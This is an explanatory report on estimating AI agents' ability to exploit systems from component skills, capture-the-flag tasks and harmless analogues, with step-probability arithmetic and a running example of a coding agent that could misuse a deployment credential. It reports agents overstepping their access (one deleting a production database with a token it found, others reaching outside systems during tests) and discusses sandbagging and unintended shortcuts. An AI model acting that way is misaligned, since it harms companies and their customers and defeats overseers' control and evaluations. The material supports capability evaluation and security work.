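# Estimating an AI agent's ability to exploit systems from component skills and harmless analogue tasks

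## What is being estimated, and why not test it directly?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. It can run commands, edit files and call other software, and it may work for hundreds of steps with little or no human oversight. Many companies now give agents access they used to reserve for staff, so the people responsible for security need to know what an agent could do with that access, or beyond it, if it tried to do harm. There is usually no direct evidence, because most agents have never tried and nobody wants to make them try on a live system. Researchers therefore estimate the ability indirectly, from separate skills, hacking exercises and harmless tasks that require the same abilities.

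### Exploitation from outside and from within

Exploitation means using a weakness in software, permissions or credentials to gain access or effects that nobody authorised. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines hacking in similar terms. Here, exploitation includes both breaking in from outside and misusing access from inside. An agent that works inside a company can do a great deal of damage with permissions it properly holds, just as an employee can empty the stockroom with a valid key. Penetration testing does not count as exploitation, because experts attack the system with its owner's consent to find the weak points first.

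A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method, often a short program, for using it. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maintainers do not know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. An N-day vulnerability is already public and usually has a fix, but many machines run for months without installing the fix.

The running example is a software company that uses a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent has access to the company's source code repository and to the build system, which tests the code and turns it into finished programs. It can also reach a deployment credential, a secret key stored in the build system that lets its holder put new software onto the machines customers use. Company policy requires an engineer to approve each release beforehand. In six months the agent has fixed several hundred bugs and has never accessed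 the credential outside an approved release. It could misuse the access it has been given by releasing code that no one approved. It could also act like an outside intruder and exploit a flaw in the build system to reach a machine it isn't authorized to use.

A similar incident occurred in April 2026, when a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. The agent needed no flaw in anyone's code to do this. The incident is weak evidence of skill at attacking, though, because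 the token was easily accessible, and the OECD entry treats the deletion as a mistake without suggesting intent.

### Ability, inclination and performance

Researchers distinguish a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do), as in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026). A system can fail a task because it lacks either one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which will probably do badly at persuasion tasks. This distinction matters when reading developers' own test reports. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of propensity to cause harm, as opposed to specific capabilities, so a top score doesn't show what the model is able to do.

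*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates having a capability (competence) from showing it (performance). It adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Similarly, a model's latent ability is what it could do if it tried fully with suitable tools, whether or not it has ever shown that ability.

Performance can fall short of latent ability for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions policy refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure failures. A model also acts through a scaffold, the program that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns, and a poor scaffold can make a capable model fail. Each attempt has a token budget as well, a cap on how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the model may process and produce.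 A model that runs out halfway through a long task scores the same as one that could not start it. Finally, the model may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

Evaluators try to close this gap through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing budget and training to draw out a model's best performance. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, Britain's AI Security Institute lists common techniques, including prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of many answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. An evaluator who skips elicitation may in effect be testing a much weaker model than the one that customers or attackers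 will use.

### Who needs the estimate

People deciding whether to release a model need this estimate. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers have largely rested their safety claims on inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. If a model cannot do it, nobody has to show that its safeguards would hold or that its good behaviour would last. Governments want the estimate too. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

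The other use concerns an agent already at work. If the coding agent has gone six months without misusing the credential, that is some evidence of restraint, provided it had the ability and the opportunity to misuse it. An agent too incompetent to do any damage would leave a similar record. Any failed attempts would show up in the logs, but an agent that could tell it would fail might not try. The difference matters most when the company installs a newer model or a better scaffold, which could make the agent competent. If the clean record depended on incompetence, the company can then no longer use it to predict what the agent will do.

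### Why not stage a real attack?

Testing an agent directly, by telling it to attack a real system, could harm people who depend on that system. When PocketOS lost its database, the rental firms that relied on it also lost service, though they had no part in the incident. A direct test could also be illegal. In most countries, a penetration test is a crime without the system owner's consent. Owners can consent only for their own systems, and most modern software runs partly on machines that belong to someone else.

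A sealed copy of the target avoids both problems as long as the seal holds, but it is hard to keep sealed because measuring an agent's full ability means removing the ordinary protections. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate counts tests that reduce or disable a model's safeguards to see the full extent of its cyber abilities among the higher-risk tests, and it warns against relying on prompts or built-in safeguards alone to contain the agent. Tests that more closely resemble an attacker's situation also tend to have more routes out. In 2026, agents in several organisations' tests reached outside systems. These included agents that the AI Security Institute had given internet access to mirror an attacker's tools, as it reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). They also included OpenAI models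 whose target went to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

Even if a real attack could be run safely, it would give evaluators only limited evidence of what the agent can do. They would learn about its willingness rather than its ability if it refused, and about only one attempt on one target if it tried and failed.

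### Three indirect methods

All the indirect methods rely on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the harmful one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the procedure: choose a measure of the harm, construct a proxy task, draw out the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate from the result to the harm. For the coding agent, the measure might be the chance that it gets unapproved code onto customers' machines in a year. The remaining steps depend on how well the proxy matches the harmful task, and the methods use different proxies.

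Evaluators can separately test the component skills of exploitation, such as finding a flaw or planning a sequence of steps. For the coding agent, they might plant a flaw in practice code and see whether the agent finds it, then ask in a separate exercise what a given credential would permit. Because no single exercise amounts to an attack, the testing is cheap and fairly safe. Evaluators then have to work out what the separate scores imply about the agent's ability to exploit a system from start to finish.

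Another approach estimates the ability from hacking exercises and security research. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the agent must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a system that its designers made vulnerable on purpose. Goemans and colleagues favour these tasks because designers can set them at any level of difficulty and can score them automatically by checking whether the agent has the string. Vulnerability research is closer to a real attack because the agent works on software that people actually use, running on the evaluator's own machines. The agent either reproduces an N-day flaw or looks for a zero-day. Both methods test whole pieces of offensive work, so evaluators have fewer separate results to combine, but an exercise with a known solution and a definite end is still very different from an unfamiliar company network.

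The remaining method uses a harmless analogue, a proxy task that makes the same demands as the harmful one without any harmful content or effect. The coding agent might face an invented puzzle world with rooms, passes and rules about who may use which pass. Reaching the goal would take the same kind of search and planning as misusing a credential. Evaluators train the model on such puzzles and measure how good it gets. They train it because prompting alone may not reveal a skill if the model avoids anything that looks like an attack, or if it is sandbagging. The method assumes that skill on the analogue carries over to the real task, which has to be tested empirically however carefully the puzzles are designed.

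### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

A success on any of these tests is stronger evidence than a failure. If the agent solves a task, it has the ability to solve that task, but if it fails, the evaluators know only that this attempt failed with these tools and this budget. This asymmetry is the central argument of *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) called it a commonplace, adding that a claim that a model cannot do something is "only as good as the effort spent asking".

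Part of the uncertainty comes from chance and can be calculated. If an agent succeeds at each independent attempt with probability *p*, the probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest value of *p* that is reasonably consistent with the failures, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies this rule to 128 attempts without a success and gets about 2.3 per cent. Deployed agents run often, and at that rate a thousand attempts would produce about 23 successes. Ten failures, a more typical number for an expensive test, are consistent with a success rate as high as 26 per cent.

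This arithmetic holds only if the set-up stays the same, and changes of set-up have produced much larger errors. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, a model long since superseded. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, it at first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common class of memory flaw. With a new scaffold from a project named Naptime, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when given several. Repeating the original test would have made the 5 per cent figure more precise without revealing how much better the model could do with a different scaffold.

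*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* distinguishes stable capability from lucky guesses, and a single solved task could reflect either. The difference matters less in security than it would for an ordinary product, because an intruder who gets in once in fifty tries has still got in. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which answers 60 per cent of a standard set of security questions should do about as well on further questions from the same set. But real tasks do not come from a standard set, so the score does not necessarily predict performance on them.

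Successes, then, establish a lower bound on the ability. To infer an upper bound from failures, an evaluator must also show that the elicitation was good enough, that the model was not sandbagging, and that the proxy was the right one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that failing a proxy task rules out the dangerous task only if success at the proxy is necessary for it. An agent that cannot solve a particular puzzle might still misuse a credential by a route that doesn't require the puzzle's skill. Companies have been quick to infer upper bounds from failures. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* cites OpenAI, which concluded from its models' limited success in cyber tests that they lacked dangerous capabilities.

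Researchers disagree about whether a sound upper bound is possible. Barnett and Thiergart think that observed behaviour can never provide one, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. Redwood Research includes an upper bound in its definition of a capability evaluation, and treats how well elicitation works as a messy empirical question. Both accept that the answer depends on whom one is worried about. If the concern is human attackers, evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at getting performance out of the model, which is demanding but conceivable. An upper bound is harder to establish for an agent acting on its own behalf, because the agent might use abilities that its evaluators never found.

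Redwood Research narrows the problem by considering a deployment in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. The organization using the coding agent can similarly hold the model version, tools and token budget constant. It then needs to bound only what this agent could do in this build system, rather than what the model could do anywhere with any tools. But it has to estimate again each time it upgrades the model or tools or raises the token budget.

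## Which skills make up exploitation?

Evaluators need a list of the component skills of exploitation before they can test them. Most lists start from the way security staff already describe attacks by people. The cyberattack chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares an exploit or a malicious program (weaponisation), gets it to the target (delivery) and uses it to break in (exploitation). The attacker then sets up lasting access (installation), controls the compromised system remotely (command and control) and finally steals, alters or destroys something (actions on objectives). The chain uses "exploitation" only for the break-in, but evaluators want to estimate an agent's ability across all seven stages.

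MITRE ATT&CK is a much finer catalogue, which the American non-profit MITRE compiles from observed attacks. It groups techniques, the specific methods attackers use, under tactics, the goals those methods serve, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that AI developers often base their models of cyber threats on both schemes.

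Defenders use the chain to choose where to intervene, because an attacker who fails at any stage cannot finish. Evaluators can likewise infer that an agent unable to complete one of the stages cannot carry out the attack, but only if the attack goes through every stage.

### From stages to tests

At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) turned the stages into tests in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They first chose seven attack types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, using records of major incidents and of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The seven were phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic), interception of communications, zero-day attacks, and two common ways of attacking websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

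Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers most. Besides analysing breach records, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to consider repeating thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet in 2010 and WannaCry in 2017. The experts estimated how many working days and what expenses each stage would require for a median-skilled Google security expert without AI tools. The researchers converted the days into money and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the attack's total cost. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and reconnaissance in seven. A model that makes such a stage cheap could enable people to carry out an attack they could not otherwise afford.

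The tests were 50 unpublished CTF challenges from the security firm Pattern Labs. Keeping challenges private reduces contamination, which is when a model scores higher because it saw the test or its solution in training. Some challenges required the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single service, others to work without alerting detection software, and others to reach a wider goal across a simulated network. The last step was to run the challenges and use the results to estimate how much the model would save an attacker at each stage of an attack.

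Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old. It could issue 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of the 50. It succeeded on 40 per cent of the challenges in staying hidden, 30 per cent in malware development, 11 per cent in reconnaissance and 6 per cent in exploiting vulnerabilities. There were few challenges per skill, so each rate is based on only a handful of successes. The rates may also reflect the form of the tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the hiding tasks were easier because they needed fewer long sequences of exact syntax, and wrong syntax was one of the model's most common failures. A general weakness like this can lower the scores on several skills at once, and fixing it can raise them all. By November 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025),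 Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the set, with between 10 and 200 attempts at each. Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved one of them.

The stages of exploitation that are hardest for people may not be the hardest for a model. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* observes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A stage that takes a human expert only an afternoon could still stop an agent, and evaluators who select stages by how long they take people may barely test that stage.

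### Skills that common benchmarks leave out

Most AI hacking benchmarks have focused on finding and exploiting flaws. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) found in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that existing tests often overlooked evasion (hiding from defenders) and persistence (keeping access over time). The longer paper also lists reconnaissance as a neglected skill. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its suite of narrow cyber tasks covers only some of the capabilities that matter in real attacks.

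Pattern Labs, which has since renamed itself Irregular, tries to fill these gaps with a system for scoring the difficulty of test scenarios. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* lists six capabilities. Benchmarks already test two of them heavily, vulnerability research and exploit development. The other four are:

- reconnaissance, both outside the target and within it
- operational security, which means staying hidden and adapting to defences
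- social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or information
- planning and orchestration, which means dividing the goal into ordered tasks and holding the plan together to the end

Irregular divides the six into 21 sub-capabilities. It leaves out general programming because other benchmarks cover it. It also leaves out anything that requires physical presence, and malware development, which it regards as a mixture of programming and skills already on the list.

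SOLVE+ rates difficulty for people, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Irregular splits a scenario into steps and scores each step for every capability except planning. It then combines the five scores, *c*₁ to *c*₅, into a step score:

ln(exp *c*₁ + exp *c*₂ + … + exp *c*₅ − 4)

The scale is roughly exponential, so the hardest capability largely determines a step's score. For example, a step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2. Irregular combines the step scores in the same way into a scenario score, then adds one-fifth of the planning score.

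Irregular applied this formula to a ten-step scenario modelled on APT29, a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scored 3.4, which is within reach of a newcomer to security research, but the whole scenario scored 5.4, which requires an experienced researcher. Planning accounts for 0.84 of the difference and the accumulation of steps for the rest. The formula reflects Irregular's judgement of what makes an operation hard for people, and the whole scenario might be harder or easier for a model, relative to its parts.

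### What the coding agent would need

To release unapproved code, the coding agent would have to notice that it can reach the deployment credential and understand that the credential permits releases to customers' machines. It would also have to plan the steps from a code change to a release, carry them out correctly, and recover if one failed. Evaluators can test each skill separately in a mock build system. They might leave a dummy credential among ordinary files and see whether the agent lists it when describing the system, or ask the agent what a set of permissions allows. They could then ask for a release plan, have the agent make an authorised release, and break one step to see whether it finds the fault.

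The agent does most of this in its ordinary work. If it has already used the credential for approved releases, the company's logs show that it can find the credential and use it correctly. It remains uncertain whether the agent understands that the credential would also work without an engineer's approval.

An outside attacker has much more to do. The table compares the two, using the average share of an attack's cost that experts surveyed by Rodriguez and colleagues assigned to each stage.

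| Stage | Share of cost | What the coding agent would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19% | Look around the build system |
| Weaponisation | 36% | Write the code it will release |
| Delivery | 8% | Nothing |
| Exploitation | 10% | Nothing |
| Installation | 3% | Nothing |
| Command and control | 6% | Nothing |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | Make the release |

The five middle stages account for about 64 per cent of the cost. The agent would skip four of them, and the fifth would only require writing code, which is already its job. These shares are only a rough guide, because the experts estimated costs for outside attackers and the final stage can be expensive for an insider too. The final stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds, the 2020 attack that reached customers through a supplier's software. SolarWinds is also the case most like the coding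 agent's. If the feared harm were prolonged spying on customers rather than a single unapproved release, the agent's access would save it less than the table suggests.

A list of the skills an outside attacker needs can still badly understate what an insider could do. An agent that scores poorly on weaponisation looks harmless on such a list, even if it could do damage without an exploit. None of DeepMind's seven attack types covers an attacker misusing access it legitimately has, though some of the challenges involve finding credentials in a network. In SOLVE+, searching a compromised machine for stored credentials scores 3 out of 10 for the extent of the search, and reading a file at a given location scores 1. Irregular also says it isn't interested in whether a model can log in to a machine with credentials it already has. That makes sense for a test meant to separate strong models from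 weak ones, but an easy login may be all the coding agent needs to do damage.

Google DeepMind uses a different, shorter list for models that might act against their own developers or users. It argues that to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, a model needs basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans. Situational awareness means working out and using the details of its own deployment. In one test, the agent must notice that a setting keeps its output too short for its task, then change its own configuration. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, so it looked much weaker on this list than on the hacking challenges. Even on a short list, one demanding requirement can produce a low estimate, but that estimate is too low if the agent can do the damage without meeting the requirement, for example without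 trying to hide.

### Is the list complete?

Irregular says it checked its list by breaking documented operations into steps, grouping similar skills, subdividing the groups to look for gaps, and comparing the result with the attack chain and ATT&CK. It concluded only that no seventh capability is important enough to justify the added complexity. It aimed to cover most of what there is to evaluate, which is enough for a benchmark. An argument that an agent can't exploit systems needs fuller coverage, because a single omitted route could make it wrong.

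Skill lists have also needed frequent revision. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, an earlier list, left out planning and orchestration because they are not specific to security, even though Irregular had found that weakness in them commonly held models back. Irregular added recognising which known flaws affect a given system in April 2025, and SOLVE+ later added planning. ATT&CK catalogues observed attacks, so it necessarily lags behind new ones. It grew from 203 techniques in MITRE's *Updates* (2024) to 227 two years later. MITRE's *Updates* of April 2026 split the tactic of evading defences into stealth and impairing defences, and the October version added techniques that involve AI.

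If lists of skills share an origin, their agreement is weak evidence that they are complete. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro names reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security as four key skill areas. It defines them in nearly the same words as Irregular's earlier list, and Irregular also supplied the original 50 challenges.

Evaluators can overestimate an agent's ability if they leave a skill off the list that every route to the attack requires, because the agent may pass all the separate tests and still fail at the attack. They can also underestimate it by omitting a whole route, since an agent that fails the tests may still succeed by that route.

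Some skills are needed only when an agent combines other skills, and separate tests easily miss them. The coding agent might correctly explain what the credential permits and make a release without errors when asked, yet never connect the two while fixing a bug. An evaluator who asks about the credential can't tell whether the agent would have noticed its relevance unprompted. The agent must also use what it learns in one step in the next, and recognise later if an early step went wrong.

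Gemini 3 Pro's results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The model solved nearly all the hard single-skill challenges but none of 13 new ones that simulated whole attacks. However, the new challenges were also harder and covered more attack types, and a series of uncertain steps will often fail even when no skill is missing. Models have since linked the stages of an attack. Irregular cites a group of autonomous agents that sustained an intrusion for several days and crossed several security boundaries.

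The same tests also show how a model can bypass a listed skill. On two of the hard challenges, Gemini 3 Pro took shortcuts the designers had not intended. DeepMind's experts counted both as successes because they judged that the shortcuts were only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved the challenges the intended way. Outside a test, a shortcut may remove far more of the difficulty. The PocketOS agent, for instance, needed no exploit, malware or concealment to do its damage, so a poor score on any of those skills would have falsely reassured the company.

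To find out which skills are necessary, evaluators can start from one harm, list the routes to it, and then list the skills each route needs. For the coding agent, the routes include using the credential directly, persuading an engineer to approve a release without reading it properly, and exploiting a flaw in the build system. The company's engineers can list the credentials and permissions in their own system fairly completely, but they cannot list flaws that nobody has found. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes tests that could reveal some of those flaws. The models attack real systems with their normal defences in place, with no planted flaws and no guidance on where to look. A successful attack may reveal a route that was missing from the list.

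## Can the chance of a whole attack be calculated from its steps?

Suppose that an attack succeeds only if all its steps succeed, and that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. The chance of the whole attack is then the product of the chances of its *n* steps:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

AISI, the AI Security Institute, uses a simulated corporate intrusion of 32 steps in its tests. An agent that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time has a 0.95³² chance, or about 19 per cent, of completing an attack of that length. If it can retry any failed step once without penalty, it fails a step only when both tries fail, so its chance of success at each step rises to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75 per cent. Its chance of completing the attack rises to about 92 per cent.

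The rule also works in reverse. An agent that completes the attack 60 per cent of the time must succeed at each of the 32 steps about 98.4 per cent of the time, because 0.984³² is about 0.6. If it can retry each failed step once without penalty, it needs to succeed only about 87 per cent of the time on each try.

Small changes in the success rate per step can greatly change the chance of completing the whole attack. At 90 per cent per step, the agent completes the attack 3 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent it does so 52 per cent of the time. Steady progress on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in completed attacks. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best models scored near zero on the hard tasks until mid-2025 and about 60 per cent by late autumn, while their scores on easier tasks rose steadily. The models and scaffolds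 also changed over that time, so compounding across steps is only one possible cause of the jump.

Small errors in measuring each step also compound into large errors in the estimate for the whole attack. If an agent succeeds in 19 out of 20 tries at a step, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 75 to 99.9 per cent. If all 32 steps were like this one, the chance of completing the attack could be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 96 per cent. Even 50 successes in 50 tries are compatible with a true rate of about 94 per cent, which would give only a 15 per cent chance of completing 32 such steps.

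Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a step. If they divide the same attack into 16 steps and apply the same 95 per cent success rate to each, the answer is 44 per cent rather than 19. The rule gives a sensible answer only if each rate comes from a task about as hard as the step it represents. Risk analysts have the same difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, estimates an attacker's chance at each step from the hardest benchmark task a model can solve.

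Using a benchmark's average score for every step adds another error. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a 20 per cent chance on three-quarters of the tasks and an 80 per cent chance on the rest. Its average is 35 per cent, which is not its chance on any of them. For a given average, variation between steps always lowers the product of their chances. If an attack has 32 independent steps and the agent gets one try at each, an average of 95 per cent gives at most a 19 per cent chance of completing the attack. If 30 of the steps never fail and the other two fail four times in five, the average is still 95 per cent, but the chance of completing the attack is 4 per cent.

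The coding agent's route has far fewer steps, so these errors compound less. If releasing unapproved code takes four steps and the agent manages each one 95 per cent of the time, it will succeed 81 per cent of the time.

### Shared causes, retries and other routes

The steps of an attack are rarely independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study of what failed tests can prove about an agent, describes an extreme case in which one hidden factor decides whether every step succeeds or every step fails. The factor might be whether the agent understands the kind of system it is attacking. If it understands the system in 10 per cent of attempts, each of two steps has a 10 per cent success rate when tested separately. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 per cent chance of completing both steps, but the true chance is 10 per cent, because whenever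 the agent gets through one step it also gets through the other.

When failures share a cause, they tend to fall in the same runs, which leaves more runs with no failures. Multiplying the steps' success rates then underestimates the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If the dependence between steps is unknown, 32 steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time could give any chance from zero, if every run contains at least one failure, to 95 per cent, if all the failures fall in the same runs.

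Shared causes also make retries less useful. The 92 per cent figure assumes that an agent that fails a step has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding when it tries again. If it failed because it misunderstands the target, it will probably fail again in the same way. If every failure repeats on retry, its chance of completing the attack stays at 19 per cent.

An agent must notice a mistake before it can retry. If it notices only half its failures, one retry per step brings its chance of completing the attack to about 43 per cent, instead of the 92 per cent it would have if it noticed them all. Unnoticed mistakes can also ruin later steps. For example, an agent that records the wrong password for a machine may spend the rest of its token budget on a plan that cannot work. Outside a test, retries are also risky, since a failed attempt can lock an account or alert the defenders.

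Other routes to the same goal raise the chance that an attack succeeds. If two independent routes each have a 19 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 34 per cent. The coding agent has at least three routes to an unapproved release, so multiplying the chances of the steps along one route leaves out whatever the others add.

### Measuring steps that the agent seldom reaches

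Evaluators can avoid the assumption of independence if they measure each step under the conditions that the earlier steps leave behind. For a task with milestones *M*₁ to *M*ₙ that the agent must pass in order, the chance of completing it is exactly

*P*(*M*₁) × *P*(*M*₂ given *M*₁) × … × *P*(*M*ₙ given *M*ₙ₋₁)

An agent that usually gets stuck early will seldom reach the later milestones. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method to address this problem. They used a human-written solution to complete the earlier milestones before the agent started. They ran the agent several times from each starting point and combined the success rates into an estimate for the whole task.

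The method needs fewer runs to estimate a small chance. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance at each of two steps, it will complete both 1 per cent of the time, and 100 full runs have a 37 per cent chance of producing no successes. A hundred runs at each step would produce about ten successes per step, enough for a rough estimate.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked such estimates against measured success rates. It used ten tasks, with 100 full runs of each task and 100 samples at each milestone. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, and involved command lines, short programs, logic and mathematics rather than hacking. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now long out of date.

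Højmark and colleagues first counted a full run as a success only if the agent had passed every milestone in order. The measured success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 per cent confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. They then counted every run that ended with the right answer, however the agent got there. The measured rate now fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low because the milestones covered only some of the ways to solve each task.

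The outcome-based count is the relevant one for security, because an attack does the same harm whichever route the agent took. Højmark and colleagues also chose tasks whose parts depended closely on one another, which favours the method. They expect a larger bias on realistic work such as debugging a large program, where there may be several sensible places to start.

When an agent could not pass a milestone even from a prepared start, Phuong and colleagues gave it more help, using a method called expert best-of-N. At each turn, the model produces *N* possible continuations, and the evaluators rank them by the probability the model assigned to them. A human expert then picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks number *i* on the list, the evaluators multiply their estimate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). The factor is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12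 for the third, so the estimate falls further the more help the agent needs.

The method halves the estimate at every turn, even when the agent needs no help. After ten turns in which the expert always accepts the top continuation, the estimate is 1 in 1,024, even if the agent would have finished every time on its own. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were too low on all the tasks and only weakly related to the real success rates. They consider the method unreliable for decisions about safety and recommend adapting statistical techniques for rare events.

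Both methods tended to underestimate agents' abilities, which is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to release an agent. The milestone method can also overestimate them, because an agent may find it easier to continue from a tidy, human-written starting point than from the state it would have left for itself.

### What repeated failure can show

If an agent fails ten runs of a whole task, its success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Failures at separate milestones can seem far more reassuring. Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on a task named "Implement paper", which had four milestones, with ten runs from the start of each milestone. Both models failed all forty runs.

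In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated that forty straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8 per cent per milestone, assuming the rate is the same at every milestone and using their stricter confidence level of 97.5 per cent. If the milestones are independent, an agent with that rate would pass four in a row about once in 17,000 tries. But if one hidden factor decides all four together, the same forty failures are compatible with an 8.8 per cent chance of completing the whole task. The lower estimate therefore depends almost entirely on ruling out a shared cause, and the forty failures cannot show whether there is one.

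A deployed agent also gets many attempts, and its chance of eventually succeeding depends on how much progress it loses with each failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that makes *B* attempts at a task with *k* milestones. Each attempt is at a single milestone and has a small chance *p* of success. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all *k* milestones in a row, and its chance of finishing is roughly *Bp*ᵏ. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, its chance is roughly (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!, which grows much faster as *B* increases.

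They applied this to the record of forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could have before its chance of finishing might exceed 1 per cent. The answer is at least 169 attempts if failures erase the agent's progress (185 by a more exact computer-assisted calculation), and 10 if it keeps its progress.

The coding agent is more like an agent that keeps its progress. Once it has recorded what the credential is for in a project file, it does not have to work that out again. It has also fixed several hundred bugs since it started work. Ten failures at each step of a test would be poor evidence about what it could do in the next six months.

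Even these limits hold only if the agent does not skip a milestone or find a way around it, does not improve between attempts, and does no better in deployment than it did from the evaluators' prepared starting points. The tests do not check these conditions. The results of Højmark and colleagues are a reason to doubt that agents will keep to the expected route.

### Partial credit

Evaluators can also let an agent run without help and record how far it gets. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, did this with ten fairly easy CTF challenges. They turned a published solution to each challenge into a list of checkpoints, such as identifying a service or recovering a password, and scored agents by the share they completed. Ten moderately priced models attempted each challenge three times, with at most 60 steps per run. On average, the best model, GPT-5.1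 Codex Max, completed 35 per cent of the checkpoints and the weakest completed 5 per cent. No agent had recovered any final flag in preliminary tests, so counting only solved challenges might have given every model zero.

An agent can score 35 per cent, meaning that it passes that share of the checkpoints on average, and have a much lower chance of completing the attack. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten successive checkpoints, and no retries, would pass about 36 per cent of them on average and complete the attack in 11 per cent of runs. An agent that always passed the first three or four checkpoints and always failed the next would have a similar score and never complete the attack.

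Judging from the logs, the later checkpoints appear to have been harder for these agents. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some repeated commands that had already failed, and others redid work because they had not saved the results. Some broke into an ordinary user's account and looked for the flag without first gaining administrator rights. But when an agent gets stuck at the third checkpoint, its run doesn't show whether it could have passed the fifth if it had started with the first four already completed.

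Checkpoints from one published solution can also miss progress made by another route, although Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such cases when they read the logs themselves. In FrontierCyber, where Irregular has no solution to work from, it instead places markers in the target, such as an app with a distinctive name on a phone. If a model with access only to the phone's browser outputs that name, it has obtained information that the browser should not have exposed, whatever route it took.

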